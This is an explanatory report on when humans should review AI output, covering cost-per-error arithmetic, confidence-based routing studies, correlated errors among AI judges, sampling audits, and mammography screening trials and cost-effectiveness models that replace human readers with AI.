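The numbers in this example are invented, except for $6, which is roughly what three minutes of an American family doctor's time costs. A service handles 100,000 cases and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. The riskiest 15% of cases contain 70% of the errors. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors they see, and a second reviewer, working independently, catches 60% of those the first one missed.

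| Design | Cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 15%, one reviewer | $90,000 | 840 | $107 |
| Riskiest 15%, two reviewers | $180,000 | 1,176 | $153 |
| All cases, one reviewer | $600,000 | 1,200 | $500 |
| All cases, two reviewers | $1,200,000 | 1,680 | $714 |

Selective review catches 70% as many errors as full review for 15% of the cost. Extending review to the other 85,000 cases costs another $510,000 and catches 360 more errors, at about $1,400 each. Adding a second reviewer to every case after that costs $600,000 and catches 480 more, at $1,250 each. Adding a second reviewer for the risky cases alone catches 336 more, at $268 each. A service that can afford more than basic selective review should therefore add a second reviewer for the risky cases before extending review to the rest.

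The result depends heavily on how well the risk score predicts errors. If the riskiest 15% of cases contain only 40% of the errors, selective review catches 480 errors at $188 each. If the score is no better than chance, those cases contain 15% of the errors, and selective review catches 180 at $500 each, which is no cheaper per error than reviewing everything.

The reviewers might not notice that the score is worthless. The cases they review would contain 300 errors instead of the 1,400 expected with a good score, so they could easily conclude that the AI had improved. An audit of the released cases would reveal the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors if the score were worthless, compared with about seven if it were good.

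The catch rate may also differ between the two groups of cases. With a good score, 9% of the answers in the risky pile are wrong, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones. But cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the reviewer.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

The simplest risk score is the AI's own confidence. This score may not help in choosing which cases to review, even if the system is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A system that is 98% confident in every answer, and right 98% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Errors that the AI makes with high confidence reach the user without review.

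Xu and colleagues used confidence to divide questions between GPT-5-mini and people recruited online. The model's confidence was similar on right and wrong answers, and on questions about detecting deception it separated the two no better than chance. Between 93% and 99% of questions stayed with the AI, so people had little opportunity to correct errors.

The test questions on which the AI was least confident were hard for both the AI and people. On these 122 questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%, so handing them all to people would have lowered accuracy. Experts would probably have done better, but a service needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases it plans to send them.

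*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two parties' judgements, such as believing the more confident one, does worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same party. The theorem doesn't establish how common those situations are, so a service can't know whether its rule helps until it has tested the rule on its own cases.

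### Automating the confident cases

A 2023 study of radiologists by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues supported giving each case either to a person or to the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a way to decide which, using a fact-checking task. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates. About 1,500 people recruited online then judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's estimate and could search the web.

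This first stage measured people's accuracy at each level of AI confidence. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they had followed the AI. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had agreed with it, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The best policy was to let people decide when the AI's estimate was between 33% and 69%, and to use the AI's verdict otherwise.

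In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried several policies:

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
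| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Selective review was more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made no significant difference. A service could therefore hide the AI's answer from reviewers in those cases, which would prevent automation bias with little loss of accuracy.

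A revision from August 2026 uses the human results from 2024 to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best selective policy would reach 86.7% and send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. It would require about 35 human decisions for each additional correct answer, compared with 20 for the older model. This small gain is uncertain because the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked.

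The participants were amateurs answering true-or-false questions, and every mistake counted equally. A doctor who can question the patient would add more than they did. The method should apply to other settings better than the numbers do, since any service can compare its reviewers with its AI at each level of confidence.

Medical imaging has an older version of this approach, called learning to defer. Researchers train a program on past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, and the program learns when to use the AI's result and when to use the clinician's. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google tested one such system, CoDoC, on stored British mammograms. Compared with double reading, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The result is now mainly of historical interest,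 because the AI models are out of date and the test did not change how any clinician worked.

People change how they work when they see the AI's assessment. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that data on unaided people would have predicted 61% accuracy on the statements the AI rated as probably false, but people who saw the AI's assessment achieved 73%. A program that learns only from clinicians working alone could similarly mispredict their accuracy when they see the AI's assessment, and so choose the wrong threshold.

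### How many expert evaluations a release rule needs

A service also needs evidence that its threshold is safe, and Cho and Sun (2026) calculate how much in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In their set-up, one AI writes an answer, and a second scores it and gives feedback. The first then revises the answer, for up to ten rounds. The service releases the answer if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person.

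Before launch, experts grade a set of trial answers that passed the second AI's check. For each combination of threshold and number of rounds, the service runs a statistical test of whether the experts found few enough errors to show that the true error rate is below a chosen limit. The test is stricter than usual because a service that tries many combinations is likely to find one that looks safe by luck. Among the combinations that pass, the service picks the one that lets it release the most answers.

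Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with an error limit of 5% and 90% confidence. After ten rounds, 11% of the answers were still wrong, so releasing all of them would have exceeded the limit.

| Release rule | Answers released | Share of released answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.95 five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Perfect score three times in a row | 1.3% | 0% |
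| Rule chosen with 1,000 expert evaluations | 2.5% on average | 1.2% |
| Rule chosen with 5,000 expert evaluations | 24.2% on average | 1.2% |

The second AI's repeated approval was not enough to keep errors below the limit. The rule that eventually passed required one perfect score within ten rounds. This rule was safe from the start, but the test confirmed that in only three of 30 simulated trials with 1,000 evaluations, compared with 29 of 30 with 5,000.

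If evaluating a trial answer costs as much as reviewing a real one, the savings from 5,000 evaluations cover their cost after about 20,700 cases. A national service would reach that number quickly, but a small practice might never reach it.

The number of evaluations depends mostly on how far the true error rate is below the limit. Halving that gap quadruples the number. In simulations with a limit of 10%, a system that was wrong 5% of the time needed 600 evaluations, and one that was wrong 9% of the time needed 16,300. A more accurate AI therefore also needs fewer evaluations in the safety test. Cho and Sun prove that no way of picking cases avoids the steep rise as the error rate approaches the limit. Running the AI more often shows how often the second AI approves an answer, but not how often an expert would.

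Revision can also produce errors that the second AI does not detect. On the 1,476 hardest questions used for calibration, 13% of answers that scored at least 0.90 on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that reached 0.90 only after revision. Requiring a perfect score nearly eliminated the problem, but the service could then release only 18% of the answers. Even with 800 evaluations, no rule met the 5% limit on hard questions.

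The 1.2% error rate comes from about three wrong answers among 250 released test questions. The "expert evaluations" came from a corrected answer key, so the study did not measure what real experts would cost or how often they would disagree. The guarantee covers only the average error rate, and only if the kind of question and the AI stay the same. A medical service would need a much lower limit than 5%. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 evaluations, even if the experts find no errors.

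### Routing by type of question

A service can also sort cases by subject, which doesn't require the AI to recognize its own mistakes. Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *AdvisorX*, asked eight academic advisers at an American university to review AI-drafted replies to four student questions and rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to let the AI handle each question. The average rating was 4.1 for a question that university documents answered directly and 2.9 for one from a student at risk of failing a course. Most advisers considered the draft reply to that student accurate but wanted to reply themselves because they thought the student needed to talk to someone.

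One adviser said that if every answer needed checking, the system "didn't help me at all". Jiang and colleagues therefore propose releasing answers to routine factual questions without review and leaving the rest to advisers. They cite an estimate that 40% of common advising questions are factual, so this could cut the number of reviews by up to 40%. They did not test such a system. It could miss a serious problem behind a routine question, such as when a student who asks for the deadline to drop a course is about to leave university.

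The advisers' preferences also show that a risk score based only on errors would leave out part of what people want from review. A law firm might similarly let an AI explain the firm's fees but have a lawyer talk to every client considering a divorce, even if the AI's advice is usually right.

People can write the routing rules themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that marked the comments on which a moderation model was reliable. When the comments resembled the model's training data, combining the model with these rules worked better than using the model or keyword rules alone. With a model trained on different data, the rules helped, but the combination did no better than keyword rules alone. The models are long out of date, but the result is a reason to retest routing rules before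 another clinic or firm adopts them.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can check a case for a few cents, so it could review every case. Its value depends on whether it makes different errors from the first AI. If both have the same wrong information about a drug, the second will approve the first's wrong dose.

Current models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too.

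Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

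n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation. For these three models, the result is 1.4. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three models from Google. Pairs of a frontier model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

In the illustrative comparison, a second reviewer on every case catches fewer additional errors if both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If ρ is the correlation between what the two reviewers miss, the second catches 480 × (1 − ρ) additional errors. With ρ at 0.56, this falls from 480 to 211, and the cost of catching each one rises from $1,250 to about $2,800. The formula also applies when both reviewers are people, because two doctors who read the same incomplete file will both miss what it leaves out.

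A company could also use AI for both steps of selective review, with a cheap model deciding most cases and a larger one deciding the uncertain ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two cheap models on 5,003 grading decisions about essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. When a cheap model was confidently wrong, the larger models made the same error 96% of the time for one cheap model and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, combining models was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than using the best single model. It saved money because the larger models cost at least 16 times as much as the cheap ones.

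A weak checker can still be worth its low price. Suppose an AI checker costs five cents a case, detects 13.5% of the 2,000 errors in the illustrative comparison and wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers. It raises 1,250 flags, and having a person review them costs $7,500 on top of the $5,000 for the AI. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the flagged errors, that fixes 162 errors at $77 each. This is less than the $107 per error for selective review, but more than 1,800 errors remain, so the checker is useful alongside human review but a poor replacement for it.

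A checker should be more useful if it has information that the first AI did not use. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment corrected every planted error that it looked up in the original company filings. A checker for prescriptions could look up each dose in a drug database instead of relying on what it learned in training.

### What sampling audits can and cannot do

Somebody has to check a random sample of an AI's answers against the truth to measure how often it is wrong, because neither its confidence nor its agreement with another AI shows this. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find the mistakes that AI judges share. Experts who audit advice can provide that set.

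In the illustrative comparison, auditing 1,000 random cases costs $6,000 at the usual $6 per review. The sample contains about 20 errors, and an auditor who catches 60% finds 12. The service has to divide those 12 by the catch rate to get the true error rate of 2%. Chance alone could put this estimate anywhere between about 1% and 3.5%. With that precision, the service would notice if an update made the AI five times worse, but not if it made the AI slightly worse. Auditors should therefore spend longer on each case than ordinary reviewers do, and the service should measure their catch rate with planted errors.

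An audit does very little for the people who use the service in the meantime. Correcting 12 errors leaves 1,988, and the 12 users may already have acted on the advice. Audits are also poor at finding rare but dangerous errors. If two of the 100,000 answers could kill someone, a sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including either of them. Cases with such high stakes need review before release, or a separate, larger sample.

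Audits can also deter carelessness if errors have consequences for the company. Suppose that a regulator audits 1% of cases, finds 60% of the errors in them and wants the company to bear the full cost of its mistakes. The charge for each error found should then be

harm ÷ (share audited × catch rate).

For $1,000 of harm, the charge comes to about $167,000. On average, the company pays for all the harm it causes, including harm that no user traces back to the advice. As with liability, the charge would work best with compulsory insurance. Without a penalty, an audit would probably change little, as was the case with the physician panels that Congress set up in 1972.

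Finding one error in an audit can also help a service find other users who were given the same bad advice. If an auditor discovers that the AI gives the wrong dose of a drug, the service can search its records for everyone who received that dose and warn them. To do this, it needs to have kept the records and to have a way to contact its users, which a chatbot that people use anonymously may not have.

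## Mammography trials that replaced human readings with AI

Most tests of selective review have used quiz questions or stored records, so wrong answers harmed nobody. The main exception is breast screening, which has produced some of the few large prospective studies that removed part of a human check on real patients. Since 2021, several European programmes have used AI to replace some of the radiologists' readings, while researchers counted the cancers found and, in one trial, the cancers missed.

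### How the MASAI trial worked

The first randomized trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Once a woman's images were ready, the hospital's image archive assigned them at random to AI-supported reading or to the usual double reading. Neither she nor the staff who took the images knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did.

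In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after first looking without them. They were told to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. Difficult cases in either group could go to a consensus meeting.

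*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings, cancers and recalls. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
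| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, counting those at consensus meetings. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds a reading, this saved about 550 hours. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers. The recall rate rose 8%, which could be due to chance, and false alarms barely increased.

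However, MASAI both removed most of the second readings and gave the remaining reader the AI's help. The trial therefore supports the two changes together, but it can't show what the second readings would have added if both radiologists had used the AI.

The risk score predicted very well which examinations would contain cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one in about 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. Reading 14 examinations once takes about ten minutes, while reading 5,000 takes 57 hours. The riskiest 7% of examinations contained 85% of the cancers found, a higher concentration than in the illustrative comparison of review designs, where the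 riskiest 15% of cases contained 70% of the errors.

The score is much weaker on cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 1.7 of one system gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, but the second barely changed, at 44.5%.

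The radiologists also used their own judgement. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group. Without that judgement, there would have been many more false alarms.

### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

The harm of removing a reader should show up in interval cancers, those that appear between screenings. The number of cancers found at screening doesn't measure this harm, partly because some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms. Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so not every one is a reading mistake. But in earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had already looked highly suspicious on the previous images.

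MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Researchers choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, before they see the results. In MASAI, the margin was 20% more interval cancers. To pass, the AI group needed a 95% confidence interval that lay entirely below 1.20 for

interval cancer rate with AI ÷ interval cancer rate with double reading.

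The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group passed. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% reduction could be due to chance. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI-supported method might result in anything from 700 fewer to 280 more interval cancers per million women screened.

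The margin would have allowed about 350 more interval cancers. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing these cancers against the reading workload, which is a value judgement about how many missed cancers to accept in exchange for the saved labour. A regulator who relaxes a review requirement for AI advice makes the same kind of judgement, usually without stating a number.

MASAI passed only because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the group without AI (about 82 and 93, calculated from the rates). If each group had had 88, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34, and the trial would have failed. For two equally good methods to have an 80% chance of passing, each group needs about 470 interval cancers. At the Swedish rate, that requires more than half a million women in total.

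Screening also found a higher percentage of the cancers that came to light in the AI group (80.5%) than in the other group (73.8%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But finding harmless cancers also raises this percentage, so it is a less reliable sign of benefit than a fall in interval cancers would be. There were 68 in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so, in the AI group and 45 in the other. The AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

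### ScreenTrustCAD's paired comparison

Karin Dembrower and colleagues took a different approach in ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every examination. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, and an examination that the AI scored above a threshold went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because all three read the same images, the researchers could count what each combination would have found:

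| Who read the images | Cancers found | Compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| One radiologist plus AI | 261 | 4% more |
| AI alone | 246 | 2% fewer |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 269 | 8% more |

Subtracting these totals shows that the AI found 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and that it missed 23 that at least one of them found. Because their mistakes only partly overlap, the AI and the radiologists can check each other better than two language models that tend to choose the same wrong answer. Once one radiologist and the AI had read an examination, the second radiologist found only eight more cancers, or one for every 6,900 readings. At 41 seconds per reading, that is about 79 hours of work for each additional cancer.

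*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) found that one radiologist plus AI recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists. AI alone must have reduced recalls by at least as much, because removing a reader can't add flags. For the same reason, two radiologists plus AI can't have recalled fewer women than two radiologists alone.

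Radiologists at the consensus meeting still decided on every recall under "AI alone". The study also can't show how radiologists behave when AI is the only other reader. They might read more carefully or rely on the AI to catch what they miss.

### PRAIM and routine programmes

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites and still had two radiologists read every examination. Each radiologist could choose to use a viewer with AI support, which tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts.

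The AI checks the radiologist's work, reversing the usual arrangement. The radiologist also forms a judgement before seeing the alert, which should limit automation bias.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and led to slightly fewer recalls. The groups were not comparable without adjustment because some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. In the raw figures, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0, and 44.5 recalls, compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results from several other methods of adjustment, but the conclusion that AI did not increase recalls depends on adjusting the figures. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which sells the system.

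Denmark's Capital Region has made AI part of its routine screening programme. One radiologist reads the examinations that the AI scores as low-risk, and two read the others. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report that this reduced readings by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women. The study compared women screened before and after the change, so other factors, such as pandemic delays to screening, could explain part of the difference.

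De Vries and colleagues' own study, GEMINI, included 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen, Scotland. After the usual double reading, radiologists reviewed 1,345 examinations that the AI would have recalled but the readers had not. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that double reading had found. Nearly two-thirds of these extra reviews took 30 seconds or less.

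The researchers then simulated dropping the second reader whenever the first reader and the AI agreed that a woman needed no recall. This would have cut the workload by 37% without missing any of the 106 cancers. Also keeping the extra looks that found the 11 additional cancers would have cut it by 31% if one radiologist did them, or 19% if three did. The number of people at the consensus meeting therefore affects the reduction in workload about as much as the choice of AI settings.

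### AI-only reading of low-risk images

At least one person still looked at every image in all of these programmes. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The German radiologists had found 45 cancers among those 262,055 women, or one in about 5,800. They recalled 3,067 of the women to find them, which is 68 for each cancer, compared with about seven in the whole study.

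Leaving those images unread would therefore have spared thousands of women a needless recall but missed at least 45 cancers at that screening. After adjustment, screening in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, because the alerts added more detections than the unread images would have lost. This result is simulated and excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

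A Spanish study published in March 2026 has since tested a workflow of this kind prospectively. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but the recall rate also rose by about 15%. In Norway's programme, if a reading takes one minute and a recall takes an hour, removing both readings for two-thirds of women would save 1.3 minutes per woman screened. A 15% rise in recalls would add back 0.3 minutes.

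| Design | Human readings that remained | Total readings | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One; two for the riskiest 7% | −44% | +29% | +8%, possibly chance |
| ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI | One | About −50% | +4% | −4% |
| PRAIM, as carried out | Two | No planned change | +18% | −2.5%, possibly chance |
| PRAIM, simulated | None for 57%; two for the rest | −57% | +17% | −15% |
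| Danish Capital Region | One for low-risk images; two for the rest | −34% | +1 per 1,000 women | −21% |
| GEMINI, partly simulated | One if reader and AI agree on no recall; otherwise two, plus extra looks | Up to −31% | +10% | −1% |
| Spanish study | None for about two-thirds | About −67% | +15% | Nearly +15% |

The studies differed in their AI products, the women screened and the usual recall rates, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. The evidence is much stronger for going from two readers to one than for going from one to none. Only MASAI both randomized women and counted interval cancers, and a radiologist still read every woman's mammograms.

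### Limits of the trials

Each result comes from a particular product and setting. MASAI tested one AI system on images from one manufacturer's machines, in a programme that recalls few women. Researchers who ran Google's system in the background at 12 British sites had to reset its threshold because the images differed from earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

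Software faults and exclusions also reduce the savings. In Aberdeen, a coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. About a tenth of the examinations it did receive fell outside its intended use, so it couldn't read them. A programme needs enough radiologists to cover such cases, or a plan for days when the AI is down.

The readers were also unusually well qualified. Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience, and no one with less than two years could read alone. The trial therefore doesn't show that an inexperienced reader with AI can replace two experts. Even experts may change their habits over time, and Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI.

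No trial has yet shown an effect on deaths from breast cancer. The PRAIM and GEMINI publications do not yet report interval cancers, so the cancers missed under those designs are still largely unknown. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a much larger British trial will test AI as the second reader with 700,000 women at 30 sites. This trial should help because it is roughly the size needed to detect a 20% rise in interval cancers reliably.

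### Why screening is easier to automate than advice

The reader in these trials only had to decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. None of the women received open-ended advice from an AI, such as a treatment plan. A treatment plan can get the diagnosis, dose or timing wrong, or leave something out, and no single score covers all of these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* also separates image tasks from open-ended reasoning, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

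A numerical score also lets a programme decide in advance how many cases people will read. Transpara's developers could calibrate its score on thousands of past mammograms with known outcomes. Chatbot developers have no comparable set of past conversations in which someone established whether the advice was right, and a model's own confidence can be a poor substitute.

Screening programs also get feedback on their mistakes, which an adviser who approves an AI's pension plan does not. A biopsy settles most suspicious findings within weeks, and Sweden's cancer registry reveals many missed cancers within a few years, even if the woman goes to another hospital.

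The consequences of an AI error are also easier to contain in mammography screening than in chatbot advice. A false alarm leads to a consensus meeting and perhaps more tests, so a person steps in before treatment. A woman whose cancer the AI misses is screened again in about two years, although that can be too late. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine may act on the answer the same day.

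Even in screening, the image doesn't contain all the information needed to decide whom to recall. In MASAI, 15% of recalls in the AI group were due to symptoms the women reported, such as a lump. A programme that lets AI clear images alone needs another way to identify these women, such as by asking about symptoms at the appointment and referring anyone who reports them to a radiologist.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to other AI advice is the trials' starting point. European screening had two readers, so MASAI could remove one and still have a radiologist look at every image. Sign-off on AI advice is usually the only human check, so removing it is closer to the Spanish design than to MASAI's.

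A comparable trial of advice is still possible where the harm shows up in records. Researchers could randomize patients who ask about their medicines to receive AI answers with or without a doctor reviewing them first, then count hospital admissions for drug reactions. If one patient in 100 had such an admission and review made no difference, the trial would need about 94,000 patients for an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% relative increase in admissions, the margin used in MASAI. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would need almost a million.

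## Cost-effectiveness models of human, hybrid and AI-only screening

The mammography trials counted readings, recalls and cancers over a few years at most. Health economists estimate whether AI saves lives and money in the long run by putting the trial results into simulations that follow imaginary women until they die. For each way of reading mammograms, the simulations add up the costs, including later cancer treatment, and the resulting health, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY equals one year of life in full health.

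### From accuracy to cost per QALY

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) simulates 100,000 British women whom the NHS invites to screening every three years from the age of 50. The model gives each woman a 9% chance of developing breast cancer by 74 and an age at which she would die of other causes. A tumour grows for a while before it causes symptoms, and screening can find it during that time if the woman attends and the reading is accurate enough. Cancers found at screening tend to be at an earlier stage, and the stage determines treatment costs, survival and the risk of recurrence. False alarms add the cost of further tests and a small loss of quality of life.

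To compare two ways of reading, A and B, economists calculate

(cost of A − cost of B) ÷ (QALYs with A − QALYs with B).

If A costs more and produces more health, the result is the price of one additional QALY. Hill and Roadevin use the NHS threshold of £20,000 per QALY. They also discount costs and health by 3.5% a year, so a benefit in 20 years counts about half as much as one today.

### The price of the last human reader

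Hill and Roadevin took the accuracy of each arrangement from the Stockholm study ScreenTrustCAD and adapted it to British women.

| Who reads the images | Cost per woman, compared with two readers | QALYs per woman, compared with two readers | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | – | – | 1,545 |
| One reader plus AI | −£31.07 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| AI alone | −£159.55 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |
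| Two readers plus AI | +£72.79 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |

Two readers plus AI prevent the most deaths, but at about £317,000 per QALY. AI alone is the best value at the NHS threshold.

In the table, keeping one human reader alongside the AI costs about £128 more per woman than using AI alone and adds 0.0001 QALY, or 53 minutes in full health. That is roughly £1.3 million per QALY, more than 60 times the threshold.

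The same reader prevents 29 deaths per 100,000 women at about £443,000 each, which sounds much more reasonable than the cost per QALY. The two figures are consistent only if each prevented death adds about a third of a QALY. That seems very low, even allowing for discounting and the extra years women spend as cancer patients after an earlier diagnosis. If each prevented death added five QALYs, the last reader would cost about £89,000 per QALY, still more than four times the threshold.

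The health effect of AI alone is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.00077 QALY to a gain of 0.00094. AI alone may therefore be worse for women's health than two readers. At the lower end of that interval, the last reader would add almost 0.001 QALY and cost £134,000 per QALY. Hill and Roadevin nevertheless report a 100% probability that AI alone is the best value. At £20,000 per QALY, even the largest loss in the interval is valued at only about £15 per woman, a tenth of the money saved.

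AI alone also does better in the simulation than it did in ScreenTrustCAD, where it found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists. In the simulation, it finds 1.7% more at screening.

### What a reading costs

The savings depend mostly on the cost of a reading, which Hill and Roadevin estimate at £25.11. They based this on the salaries of radiologists and radiographers, adjusted for experience, temporary staff, workload and disagreements between readers. At £95 an hour, £25.11 pays for about 16 minutes of a consultant's time, but a recorded reading takes about a minute.

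Other models use much lower prices. *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) models the same NHS programme with a price of £5.90, including overheads and training, and £10.30 for a temporary reader. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) uses €2.70, because radiologists at the researchers' hospital cost €79 an hour and read 29 women's images in that time.

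Nearly all of the saving from replacing both readers with AI comes from the price of a reading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a woman attends 70% of her seven screenings. After discounting, these count as about 3.7 screenings, or 7.4 readings with two readers. At £25.11 each, the readings cost £186. The AI costs £5.91 per screening (£2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and oversight), or £22 in total. Replacing both readers therefore saves about £164, close to the £159.55 in the full model.

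The next table applies lower prices and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Price of one reading | One reader plus AI, compared with two readers | AI alone, compared with two readers | Price of keeping the last reader, per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25.11 (Hill and Roadevin) | saves £31 | saves £160 | £1.3 million |
| £10.30 (temporary reader) | costs £24 more | saves £50 | £740,000 |
| £5.90 (consultant with overheads) | costs £40 more | saves £17 | £570,000 |
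| £1.60 (one minute at £95 an hour) | costs £56 more | costs £14 more | £410,000 |

One reader plus AI is cheaper than two readers only if a reading costs more than about £17, which is well above even the price of a temporary reader. AI alone is cheaper than two readers if a reading costs more than about £3.50. At £1.60 a reading, two readers are cheaper than either option. Hill and Roadevin tested doubling the cost of the AI, but they did not lower the price of a reading in their one-way tests.

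The lowest price is probably too low for the NHS, which is short of radiologists. But an hour of a radiologist's time would have to be worth 16 times their hourly wage to justify £25.11.

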